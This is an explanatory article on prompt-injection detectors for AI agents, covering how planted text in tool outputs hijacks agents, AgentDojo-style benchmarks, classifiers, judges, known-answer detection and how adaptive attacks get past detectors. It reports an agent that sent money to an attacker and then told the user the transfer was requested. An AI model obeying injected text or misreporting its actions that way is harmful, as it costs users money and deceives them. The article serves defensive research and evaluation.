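# Language-model detectors for prompt injection in AI agents: evasion, false alarms and denial of service

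## How tool outputs hijack agents, and where a detector sits

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by calling tools, which are programs that fetch emails, open web pages, read files or move money. The model reads the text each tool returns, called the tool output, and then chooses its next step. Much of that text comes from people the user has never dealt with. An indirect prompt injection (injection for short) is text that a third party plants in a tool output to change what the agent does. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it against Bing's chat assistant, which then ran on GPT-4. One common defence is a detector, a separate model that checks each tool output for injections.

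The attacker only needs access to something the agent will read, not to the agent itself. Greshake and colleagues listed web pages that a search turns up, emails sent directly to an assistant, and code in public repositories. By 2026, security companies were finding such text in real websites and emails. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Three months later, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Barracuda had found phishing emails that target both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant.

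### The agent loop

In one task from AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs for testing agents, a user asks an agent with access to a bank account to pay a bill stored in a text file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a request, and an agent running the same loop would pay the bill as follows.

1. The program that runs the agent puts the user's request into a prompt, along with standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends the prompt to the model.
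2. The model replies with a tool call: read the file.
3. The program runs the call and appends the file's text to the prompt.
4. The program sends the longer prompt back to the model, which replies with a second tool call, this time a payment.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool.

An agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times for one request. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the full previous one, until the conversation grows too long and the program condenses it. A sentence that enters at step 3 can therefore influence every later decision in the run, including decisions unrelated to the file.

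When there is no attack, the agent should act on what the file contains. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which proposes a way to restrict agents' actions, gives a harmless example. The user asks the agent to pay an electricity bill described in a file, and the agent correctly takes the amount, 156.90 euros, and the account number from that file. An agent that ignored everything in the file could not pay the bill.

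Now suppose someone else can edit the file and adds a passage asking the agent to transfer money to another account before it deals with the bill. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) shows a run of this attack. The agent read the file, sent 50 dollars to the attacker's account, described the transfer as something the user had requested, and only then turned to the bill. In a second run on the same file, the agent made no transfer, but it didn't pay the bill either. It found little in the file beyond a heading and asked the user whether there was another invoice to look at.

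### Why a model has no built-in boundary

Databases had a similar-looking problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models allow no equivalent fix, because a model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. The user's request and the text of the bill are both just parts of that sequence.

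Developers use tags in the prompt to mark which text comes from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to give the tool's text less authority. But models learn to respect the tags imperfectly. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge where a text comes from largely by how it sounds, even when the tag gives a different source. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the paper's internal measure of this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

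David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its privileges. On this view, a language model will always be confusable, unlike ordinary confused deputies, which can be fixed, so the sensible aim is to make attacks rarer and less damaging. Detection is one of the measures that try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. It may still be worth having, but buyers should distrust any product that promises to stop all injections.

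### The detector's place and its two goals

A detector works between the tools and the agent, at step 3 of the loop, after the tool has returned the bill's text and before the program appends it to the prompt. If the detector passes the text, the run continues as before. If it flags the text, the deployment studied in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) either drops the output or stops the task and asks a person.

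Liu sets two goals for a detector. It should pass harmless tool outputs, so that users get their tasks done, and it should flag injected outputs at a setting that still meets the first goal. Without that condition, a detector could catch every injection by flagging every output, which would leave the agent unable to read anything. The attacker controls part of what some tool returns, such as an email body, a product review or a table cell, but cannot touch the user's request, the agent or the detector. The planted text may ask for a consequential action like a transfer, for some unrelated piece of work, or for a change in how the agent answers the user's question.

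A detector can flag a harmless tool output even when the text doesn't look suspicious. In one of Liu's examples, a user asks the agent to update a password and pay a bill, and the password tool returns a short confirmation that the password has changed. PIGuard, a freely available detector, gave that confirmation the highest possible injection score. A deployment that drops flagged outputs would have failed the task even though nobody was attacking it.

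Detectors compete with three other kinds of defence:

- Developers can train the agent's own model to ignore instructions that arrive in tool outputs.
- They can isolate untrusted text from the component that plans the agent's actions.
- They can limit what the agent is able to do, for instance by blocking payments to accounts the user has not approved.

David C puts most weight on this last kind of limit, which ordinary code enforces. Detectors are still the easiest defence to adopt because, as Liu points out, they require no change to the agent or its model. A team that rents its model from another company usually cannot retrain it, and isolation means redesigning the agent. Adding a detector means passing each tool output through one more model before it enters the prompt.

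### Five measures

Two measures describe the detector and three describe the agent. The counts below are invented.

| Measure | Meaning | Invented count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless tool outputs that the detector flags | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| Detection rate | Share of injected tool outputs that the detector flags | 140 of 200 | 70% |
| Benign utility | Share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks | 80 of 100 | 80% |
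| Utility under attack | Share of user tasks the agent completes correctly while injections are present | 240 of 400 | 60% |
| Attack success rate | Share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved | 60 of 400 | 15% |

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate that goes with it. Most detectors produce a score, and whoever deploys one picks the threshold above which it flags text. Lowering the threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless text. The 70% in the table is the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, and the same detector would have a higher detection rate at 5%.

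Even a 1% false-positive rate can be too high, because harmless tool outputs far outnumber injected ones. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) concludes that a detector is usable only with a very low false-positive rate. Suppose an agent service handles 100,000 tool outputs, of which 100 carry injections. At the rates in the table, the detector flags 70 of the injected outputs and 999 of the harmless ones, or about fourteen false alarms for each injection caught.

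The last two rows of the table describe the same 400 runs, but they need not add up to 100%, because an agent can send money to the attacker and then pay the user's bill. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, counts the two outcomes separately, so one run can include both. AgentDojo's original definition is stricter and counts the user's task as solved only if the run has no harmful side effects. If both the attacker and the user got what they wanted in 20 of the 400 runs by *SecOPD*'s count, then neither did in 120. The second bill-paying run above would be among those 120, and it would satisfy an attacker who only wants to stop the agent. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version of the benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, accordingly describes utility under attack as a measure of robustness to denial of service, meaning attacks that aim to stop or slow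 an agent.

### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the three most common benchmarks for agent security, according to *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduces a newer one. AgentDojo simulates four workplaces: an office account with email, calendar and cloud drive, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has made-up data and working tools that can read and change it.

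Every user task comes with the sequence of tool calls that solves it and code that checks, after the run, whether the agent succeeded. Attacker goals, such as sending money to a given account, have their own checking code. The benchmark pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace, and each pair is one security case. NIST, the US standards institute, calls such a pair a hijacking scenario, in which the agent starts on a legitimate task and encounters data containing an attack.

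| Workplace | User tasks | Attacker goals, first version | Security cases, first version | Security cases, version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

Debenedetti and colleagues check success with code because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a language model grading the run, which is how other benchmarks measure success. The stored tool calls show which outputs the agent has to read, so the benchmark can put the planted text in one of them, such as the bill in the banking example. The calls also let researchers study detectors without running an agent. Liu replayed the calls for all 97 tasks in an environment with no attacks and collected 339 tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, so any flag on them is a false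 alarm.

Results from different versions of AgentDojo are not quite comparable. The number of office cases more than doubled between the two versions in the table, partly because *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a US government extension of the benchmark, added attacker goals that involve stealing data in bulk. Their share of all cases rose from 38% to 59%, so an overall average now depends much more on how an agent handles email and calendars.

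The attacks are a weaker part of most evaluations, which reuse a fixed text that comes with the benchmark. When Debenedetti and colleagues introduced AgentDojo, they warned that it is easy to build a defence that stops any one known attack but fails against an attacker who adapts. They designed the benchmark so that others could add new attacks. One of the first defences they tested was a detector, which markedly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed.

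The tasks are also short, averaging only three steps according to *AgentDyn*, which makes a detector with occasional false alarms look better than it would on longer tasks. If each harmless output independently had a 1% chance of being flagged, a task with three outputs would have about a 3% chance of at least one false alarm. A task with a hundred outputs, well within the range that Bolin describes for Codex, would have a 63% chance.

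## How detectors decide that a text contains an injection

In the banking example, one file holds both a real bill and a planted request to send money to a stranger. A detector must either pass or flag the whole file. The simplest detectors read only the file. Others also read the user's request, or the payment the agent is about to make. The extra text helps them distinguish a planted instruction from a legitimate one, but the check usually takes longer.

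### Classifiers

A classifier is a language model, usually a small one, that developers have fine-tuned on texts labelled harmless or malicious so that it outputs a score instead of a written reply.

1. The program splits the text into tokens and, if there are too many for the model to take at once, into segments.
2. The model encodes each segment as a list of numbers that represents its content.
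3. A final layer converts those numbers into a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the segment is malicious.
4. The program flags the file if the highest score reaches a threshold.

If p(x₁), …, p(xₙ) are the scores of the n segments and t is the threshold, the rule is to flag the output when

max p(xᵢ) ≥ t.

The default threshold was 0.5 for the fifteen detectors that Liu compared.

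Detectors learn to assign scores through training. For each labelled example, developers compute a loss from the score p, typically −log p if the text is malicious and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless, and adjust the model to reduce it. A malicious example that scores 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.3. The model can lower its loss by using any feature that separates the two groups of examples. The loss does not measure whether an agent would obey the text, or whether the user would object if it did. If most of the malicious examples include a command to disregard earlier instructions, the classifier can reach a low loss by learning to spot such phrases, and it may then miss an injection worded as a polite request for a transfer. Liu found that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs, as one would expect from this kind of training.

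The security company Protect AI made a popular classifier by fine-tuning DeBERTa, a text-encoding model from Microsoft. The training data combined public collections of prompts with injections based on research papers, security competitions and user feedback. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports 95.25% accuracy on 20,000 prompts from collections not used in training. The classifier caught 99.74% of the attacks, and 91.59% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. These figures imply that about half the prompts were attacks and that the false-positive rate was about 9%. In the imagined service with 100,000 tool outputs and 100 injections, that rate would produce more than 9,000 false alarms.

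According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the two Prompt Guard 2 classifiers, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, label a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. Meta dropped the previous version's separate label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions by accident, because it found that category too broad to be useful. Meta also added a term to the loss that keeps the model from fitting the harmless training examples too closely, which makes it more precise on unfamiliar text.

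On a private test set, the larger new model detected 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, up from 21.2% for the previous version. Jailbreaks are attempts by users to get around a model's safety training, so this result is weak evidence of how well the model detects injections in tool outputs. In Meta's more relevant test on AgentDojo, the larger model prevented 81.2% of attacks at a setting that reduced the agent's utility by 3%.

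### Long tool outputs

Both companies' classifiers take 512 tokens at a time, which is less than 400 words of ordinary English. Web pages and email threads are often much longer. Protect AI's example code cuts the text off at the limit. If an agent opens a 3,000-token page, the classifier reads only the first 17%, and an injection in the rest cannot affect the score. When Liu ran the fifteen detectors as their documentation describes, eleven cut off long inputs, seven at 512 tokens and four at 2,048.

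A detector can instead score every part of a long text. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the developer documentation for the same classifiers, recommends splitting the text into segments and scanning them in parallel. A boundary between segments can split an injection into two fragments that each look harmless. The detector in the networking company F5's AI gateway, documented in *Prompt Guard*, addresses this by overlapping neighbouring segments. Operators can choose segments of 32 to 512 tokens. Smaller segments can run faster but may leave out context that the classifier needs.

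Splitting also makes false alarms more likely, because one high-scoring segment is enough to flag the whole output. The 3,000-token page fills six segments without overlap, so a 1% risk per segment can reach about 6% for the page. A threshold that works on short prompts can therefore be too low for web pages, and developers need to set it using outputs as long as those their agent reads.

### Judges

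A judge is a general-purpose language model that a developer prompts to give a verdict. The prompt can include the user's request, so the judge can compare what the user wanted with what the agent is doing.

Guardrails, OpenAI's set of add-on checks for developers, includes a judge. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the judge runs twice for each tool call. Before the call, it compares the proposed action with the user's goal. If the user asked about the weather in Tokyo and the agent tries to wire money, the judge should block the transfer. After the call, it compares the returned data with the goal, and it should block a weather report that also contains the user's bank balance.

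That weather report contains no instruction. The judge checks whether an action or a piece of data fits the user's goal, so it can catch an injection with ordinary wording once the agent acts on it. This check helps much less when the attacker's goal resembles the user's, because a payment to the wrong account, for example, looks reasonable in a task that involves paying a bill.

For each check, the judge returns a description of the action, a yes-or-no verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. The example configuration sets the threshold at 0.7. Liu obtained scores from two smaller judges in another way, by asking whether the tool output tries to make the assistant do something the user did not request and then reading the probabilities that the model assigned to each answer:

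score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

Which injections a judge catches depends heavily on the wording of the question it is given. Liu's prompt asked about actions and told the judge to ignore ordinary requests between people, so a judge that followed it closely would not flag an injection that only changes how the agent words its answer.

OpenAI tested its judge on 1,000 synthetic agent runs, half of which contained a misaligned action or output. At a 1% false-positive rate, the default model, GPT-4.1-mini, caught 98.6% of the misaligned runs and GPT-5 caught 99.8%. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano caught none at that rate, although it ranked the runs fairly well overall. It probably gave its highest confidence score to more than five of the 500 harmless runs, so no threshold could flag anything without exceeding 1% false positives.

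The high scores come from a fairly easy test. In the one example OpenAI gives, a user asks the agent to schedule a meeting, and the agent also looks up the user's bank accounts. A judge that handles such cases well might still fail to notice a wrong account number.

### Known-answer detection

A judge uses the same kind of model as the agent under attack, so an injection may hijack the judge too. Known-answer detection, which Yohei Nakajima proposed online in 2022, uses this weakness to detect injections. The developer tells the detector's model to repeat a random string, called the secret key, and to ignore the tool output that follows. If the tool output is harmless, the model should repeat the key. If it contains an injection, the model may obey the injection instead, so the detector treats a missing key as a sign of an attack.

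Written as a rule, with g for the detector's model, s for the instruction to repeat the key k, and x for the tool output:

flag x if k does not appear in g(s followed by x).

This method works only if the detector's model is easy to hijack. If the model resists the injection, it repeats the key and the detector lets the file through, even though the agent's own model might be less resistant. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025; a different Liu from the one who compared fifteen detectors) therefore fine-tuned the detector's model to be more vulnerable than usual.

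They trained the detector in a game against a simulated attacker. They started from 500 text-summarising tasks and repeated three steps for three rounds.

1. They picked one task at random to serve as the attacker's goal and treated the others as tasks that users might want done.
2. Holding the detector fixed, they searched for a string of tokens to place between the harmless text and the planted task. The string had to make the detector repeat the key, so that the attack would go unnoticed, while still making the application's main model carry out the planted task.
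3. Holding that string fixed, they updated the detector so that it would lose the key on the attacked texts and repeat it on the clean ones.

The attacker maximises a quantity that the detector's training then minimises, so the method is called minimax. Let D(x) be the detector's loss for repeating the key after reading x, which is low when it repeats the key. Let A(x) be the main model's loss for giving the attacker's desired answer, which is low when the attack works. The objective is:

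minimise over detectors: average of [ max over attacks ( −D(attacked text) − α·A(attacked text) ) ] + β · average of D(clean text).

The attacker tries to lower both losses on the attacked text. The detector is trained to raise D on attacked text and lower it on clean text. The weights α and β balance these aims, and both were 1 in the main experiments. The simulated attacker knows the secret key, but a real attacker would not.

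Liu and colleagues tested the fine-tuned detector on seven language tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarising, with 35,700 attacked texts from nine published attacks. The false-positive rate was at most 1% for any task, and the detector missed at most 7% of the texts from any one attack. On the same clean texts, known-answer detection without fine-tuning had false-positive rates of up to 10%. A 7-billion-parameter model asked directly whether the text contained injected instructions was almost useless, with false-positive rates between 89% and 100%.

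The researchers also tested DataSentinel against adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises to get past a particular defence. It missed at most 6% of these, except when the user's task and the attacker's task were both to judge whether a text was positive or negative. In that case it missed 87%. An attacker who only wants to change the answer to the user's own question can do so with suitably worded data, which contains no instruction for the detector's model to follow. Other researchers have since broken known-answer detection with attacks designed for it, even when the attacker does plant an instruction.

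The original tests of DataSentinel used short passages from language datasets, which don't much resemble the records and confirmations that tools return. When another team tested the detector on tool outputs, the false-positive rate ranged from 0% for shopping agents to 48% for entertainment agents.

### Instructions that belong to the task

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most detectors raise false alarms because they treat any instruction as an attack. Harmless tool outputs often contain instructions. For example, a writing assistant might call a grammar tool that advises it to simplify complex sentences, and the user wants it to follow that advice. A detector that reads only the tool output has no information about what the user wants.

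AlignSentinel sorts tool outputs by whether they contain an instruction that conflicts with the user's task, an instruction that supports it, or no instruction. It treats only the conflicting instructions as injections. To tell the classes apart, it uses the language model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on each earlier token. Jia and colleagues found that tokens in a conflicting instruction draw less on the user's request than tokens in harmless tool outputs do.

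AlignSentinel records the attention between each token in the tool output and each token in the request, for every head of every layer. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads gives 1,024 numbers per pair of tokens, so a 3,000-token page and a 50-token request produce about 150 million numbers. One version of the detector averages these over all pairs and passes the 1,024 averages to a small classifier. A second version runs each pair's numbers through a small encoder before averaging, which preserves local irregularities that averaging first would hide. The second version was more accurate in most tests.

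Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write the data, which covered eight fields, such as coding, shopping and teaching, with ten agents in each. They trained the detector on eight agents per field and tested it on the other two. The better version wrongly flagged about 1% of clean tool outputs and missed 2% to 3% of injections, whichever of three open models supplied the attention. Errors were also rare when they trained the detector on four fields and tested it on the other four, and when they tested it on tool outputs from another team's benchmark.

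The results are good evidence that attention carries information about whether an instruction fits the task. They are weaker evidence of how well the method would work in deployment, because the same model generated the training examples and most of the test examples. The method also requires access to the model's attention, so a team that uses a closed model would have to run an open one beside it.

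### Tracing an action to the text behind it

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the agent's next action and looks for the text that led to it. The detector therefore runs later in the loop than a classifier, after the agent has read the bill file and proposed a payment but before the program makes it.

1. An open model, by default Llama 3.1 8B, reads the user's request, everything the tools have returned so far and the proposed action. AgentWatcher averages the attention that the action's tokens pay to each earlier token.
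2. It slides a window of ten tokens over the tool outputs and finds the place with the most attention. It keeps this window together with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it.
3. It repeats the search until it has three passages that do not overlap, or 630 tokens in all.
4. A second model, called the monitor, reads the passages, a summary of the user's task, the proposed action and a list of written rules. It writes a short explanation, gives a verdict and copies out any injection it has found.

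The margins are wide because attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, rather than on the words that matter. They also reduce the risk of splitting an injection, which happens when a detector cuts text at fixed points.

Some rules define an injection as text that takes control away from the user's task, for instance by moving funds or adding unrequested work. Others list exceptions. Under one exception, the monitor should treat content as harmless if it comes from a source the user named, such as an email from Alice that the user asked the agent to read. This should prevent many false alarms, but read literally it would also excuse a planted transfer in one example, where the user had named the electricity-bill file containing it. The monitor still flagged that transfer as an attempt to control funds and override the task, so it seems not to apply the exception literally.

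On 200 AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, Wang and colleagues reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, while benign utility fell from 73% to 71%. The written rules and the monitor probably account for most of the reduction in attacks' success. When the monitor was given all the tool outputs without the tracing step, the attack success rate was the same and benign utility was 70%. Tracing helped more on some long inputs, reducing one attack's success rate from 10% to 3% on a set of code-completion tasks. Adaptive attacks on the same tasks, including some that contained text addressed to the monitor, succeeded at most 9% of the time.

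AgentWatcher still misclassified some harmless requests from third parties. In one test, the user wanted to buy a set of pencils. The agent's tool outputs included an email from Alice, who asked for a replacement light bulb and gave her login details. The monitor flagged the email as an injection, although the benchmark counts it as harmless. A rule that allows this email but blocks a similar one from an attacker would be hard to specify. The check is also slow, at about eight seconds, and Wang and colleagues recommend running it only before risky actions such as shell commands.

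### Several models arguing a case

Wu and Maslowski (2025), in *CourtGuard*, split the judge's work among three models. One generates an argument that the text is an injection, another generates an argument that it is harmless, and a third takes both as input and outputs a verdict. They thought a single judge's reply often assumed an answer at the start and then justified it.

The extra models reduced false alarms but worsened detection in most cases. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, the system let through 74% of tricky harmless prompts, up from 58%, but caught 74% of emailed injections, down from 96%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, detection on the same emails fell from 60% to 15%. Wu and Maslowski conclude that a single judge is the better detector overall. They tested only static attacks, which nobody had revised to beat the system.

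### The case for using a detector

The slowest design takes about a thousand times as long as the fastest classifier. The times below come from different machines and input lengths, so they are only a rough guide. The figures in the first row come from Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner*, the documentation for a tool built around the company's classifier.

| Detector | What it reads | Time per check |
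|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's classifier | Tool output | 8 milliseconds on an optimised GPU, up to 421 on an ordinary cloud machine |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Tool output, in segments | 92 milliseconds per full segment, or 19 for the smaller model |
| OpenAI's Guardrails judge | User's goal, with the proposed call or the tool output | 1.5 seconds (median, default model) |
| DataSentinel | Tool output | 1.6 seconds, or 0.7 with a smaller model |
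| AlignSentinel | User's request and tool output | One pass of an open model, plus a small classifier |
| AgentWatcher | User's task, proposed action and the passages behind it | 8.2 seconds |
| CourtGuard | The text under examination | Several seconds, for three model calls |

A classifier adds little delay to an agent that takes seconds to choose each step. Even DataSentinel's 1.6 seconds added only about 10% to the 15.3 seconds that the main model needed for a task on Liu and colleagues' hardware, and fine-tuning the detector cost them 90 cents in rented computing time. Judges slow long runs more, since two checks per tool call at 1.5 seconds each would add about five minutes to a task with a hundred calls.

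Because a detector does not modify the agent, one detector can also protect many agents. Liu and colleagues trained DataSentinel against a single main model, and it missed at most 1% of attacks tuned to four others. Wang and colleagues tested AgentWatcher with seven agent models, including closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At most 1% of attacks succeeded with each model, and benign utility fell by one to four percentage points. A company can therefore switch to a new agent model without rebuilding its defence.

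Good performance on known attacks is also useful, because many attackers reuse published techniques. Meta presents Prompt Guard 2 mainly as protection against these techniques, and suggests that operators also use its flags to identify attackers. A skilled attacker may get past such a filter, but it still blocks and records the attacks that take the least effort.

The strength of this case depends on how well the developers' own results carry over to other text. Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81% of attacks in Meta's AgentDojo test. On the tool outputs in Jia and colleagues' benchmark, it raised no false alarms but missed 70% to 100% of the injections, depending on the field.

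## How accurate detectors are on the text agents read

Developers often choose a detector by its score on a public benchmark, but a high score doesn't guarantee that it will work in an agent. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025) compared free detectors on BIPIA, a benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and other documents. PIGuard caught 96% of the attacked emails and 94% of the attacked tables, and Mozilla.ai concluded that it was an effective detector of indirect injections. Liu got a similar result on BIPIA, where PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. But PIGuard caught only 2.1% of attacks in tool outputs from AgentDojo at the same false-positive rate.

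### Tool outputs with certain labels

Liu got harmless tool outputs by replaying AgentDojo's stored tool calls in an environment with no attacks. To get outputs that were certain to contain an injection, Liu planted an attack everywhere AgentDojo lets an attacker write and ran the same calls again. Liu labelled each output from the second run injected if its text differed from the first run's, and harmless if it was the same.

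Because the calls are fixed, only the planted text can make the outputs differ between the two runs. A live agent might have made different calls on the second run, which could also have changed its outputs.

Liu first tried labelling the outputs by searching each one for the attack text, which seems simpler. The search missed every copy of one multi-line attack because AgentDojo formats its outputs in YAML, a plain-text layout for records, which breaks long passages into new lines. Those outputs were labelled harmless, so any detector that correctly flagged them would have appeared to raise false alarms.

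Three attack wordings produced 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs on AgentDojo. Liu repeated the procedure on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and obtained 1,533 harmless outputs from 675 tasks. Because τ-bench has no attacks, Liu added 62 from an older collection, InjecAgent, to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. This gave 584 injected outputs. The BIPIA test used 1,200 clean emails, tables and code answers, and 2,435 with an attack inserted.

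The 585 harmless AgentDojo outputs are only 195 distinct outputs, each counted once per attack wording. At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector can wrongly flag only about two of those 195, so a couple of unusual outputs can change its result a lot. For one of the two judges in the study, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate ran from 27% to 75%.

### Results on three benchmarks

The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors. The previous section describes the classifiers Protect AI v2 and Prompt Guard 2. The last four date from 2026, and Sheltron, Wolf Defender and Horizon-Labs were designed for text that reaches agents.

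The false-positive columns use each detector's default threshold. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's harmless outputs. The detection columns instead use a threshold set so that the detector flags 1% of the harmless text in that benchmark.

| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Tasks blocked, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
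|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
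| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

At its default threshold, PIGuard catches 73% of AgentDojo's injections but also flags 20% of the harmless outputs in the same set. Some harmless outputs score so high that a threshold high enough to let them through also lets through almost every injection. On BIPIA, PIGuard gives harmless and injected texts clearly different scores, so this problem doesn't arise.

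Rankings by detection barely carry over from one benchmark to another. Liu compared them using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank the detectors in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, where Prismor and Sheltron roughly swapped ranks. Fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but a team that chose the top detector on one benchmark could easily get one that performs poorly on another.

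False alarms are more predictable. The rank correlation between false-alarm rates on the two agent benchmarks was 0.67, so a detector that flags many harmless outputs on one usually does so on the other, though the rates can still differ widely, as Prismor's do. A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary prose is a poor guide to its rate on tool outputs, and can be much lower or much higher. Protect AI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, far below its rates on tool outputs. Another detector, Qualifire Sentinel, flagged 18% of a mix of software documentation, emails and web text, but under 1% of AgentDojo's outputs.

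The best detectors did well on both agent benchmarks. Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of injections on AgentDojo and all 584 on τ-bench. At its default threshold, it flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs and about 11 of τ-bench's 1,533. When Liu tried five other attack wordings on AgentDojo, Horizon-Labs caught 87.9% of the injections. Wolf Defender did nearly as well, and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 caught more than half the injections on each benchmark with almost no false alarms. The poor results of PIGuard and Protect AI v2 therefore don't apply to detectors in general.

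Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender also beat the judges on AgentDojo, although each is less than a twentieth the size of either judge. The 7-billion-parameter judge caught 57% of the injections in AgentDojo and 54% of those in τ-bench, while the 8-billion-parameter judge caught 55% and 78%. The judges might do better with a different prompt, because Liu tried only one. All of these detection rates come from static attacks, and an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would lower its rate.

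The leaders do much worse on BIPIA, partly because its attacks have a wider range of goals. Every AgentDojo attack is meant to trigger an action such as sending money. Some BIPIA attacks are meant to make the model do a harmless but unrelated task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, but no other detector or judge caught more than 39%. Detectors and judges differed in which other attacks they missed. Sheltron caught 87% of attacks that change how the model answers the user's question, while one judge caught 1%. That judge did much better than Sheltron on attacks that make the model run harmful code.

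### Training on the right kind of text

PIGuard's training data is public, so Liu could check it. The data includes 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, which are full emails, tables and code answers, some with attacks. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's data contains 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half and none from the test half.

PIGuard's 95.1% in the table comes from the test half alone. Adding the other half raises it only to 97.9%, so memorised attacks explain little of the score. PIGuard has an advantage because its developers trained it on documents like BIPIA's, with attacks inserted in the same way.

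PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts, not as part of tool outputs. On τ-bench, where all the injections have the same form, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs whose attack was in its training data and 55.8% of those whose attack was not. The small difference is probably noise, since the second group has only nine attacks. But if having seen an attack's wording helped much, PIGuard should have caught a clearly higher share of the first group.

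Horizon-Labs is the opposite case. Its developers trained it on public datasets that include injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched the five relevant datasets for attacks from BIPIA, AgentDojo and InjecAgent and found none. Liu concludes from the two cases that the form of the training inputs matters much more than overlap in the attack text.

This conclusion is plausible but rests on two detectors, because the other developers publish too little about their training data. The search also finds only exact copies, so it would miss a paraphrased attack. Two rows of the table don't fit the conclusion well. Sheltron caught only 20% of AgentDojo's injections even though its developers trained it on agent data, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 69% even though its documentation mentions no agent data.

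The style of the attack probably matters too. AgentDojo's attacks are explicit commands addressed to the model, which is what Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 to flag. Prismor also catches AgentDojo's commands but misses most of InjecAgent's attacks, which are less direct. Liu's explanation is similar, that Prismor's developers fine-tuned it on injections written as prompts.

Unfamiliar input can make a detector less accurate even when it contains useful information. Sheltron can accept a statement of the user's goal, although its documentation doesn't describe this use. When Liu supplied the user's request, Sheltron ranked injected outputs above harmless ones more reliably overall, but its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20% to 9% on AgentDojo. On τ-bench, its false-positive rate at the default threshold rose from 4% to 70%.

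### Trigger words and over-defence

Some false alarms come from single words. *InjecGuard* (Li and Xiaogeng Liu, 2024) uses the term over-defence for a detector's tendency to flag harmless text because it contains words common in injections. In the paper's example, a programmer asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code. Protect AI v2 gives the word "ignore" most of its attention and flags the question as an injection.

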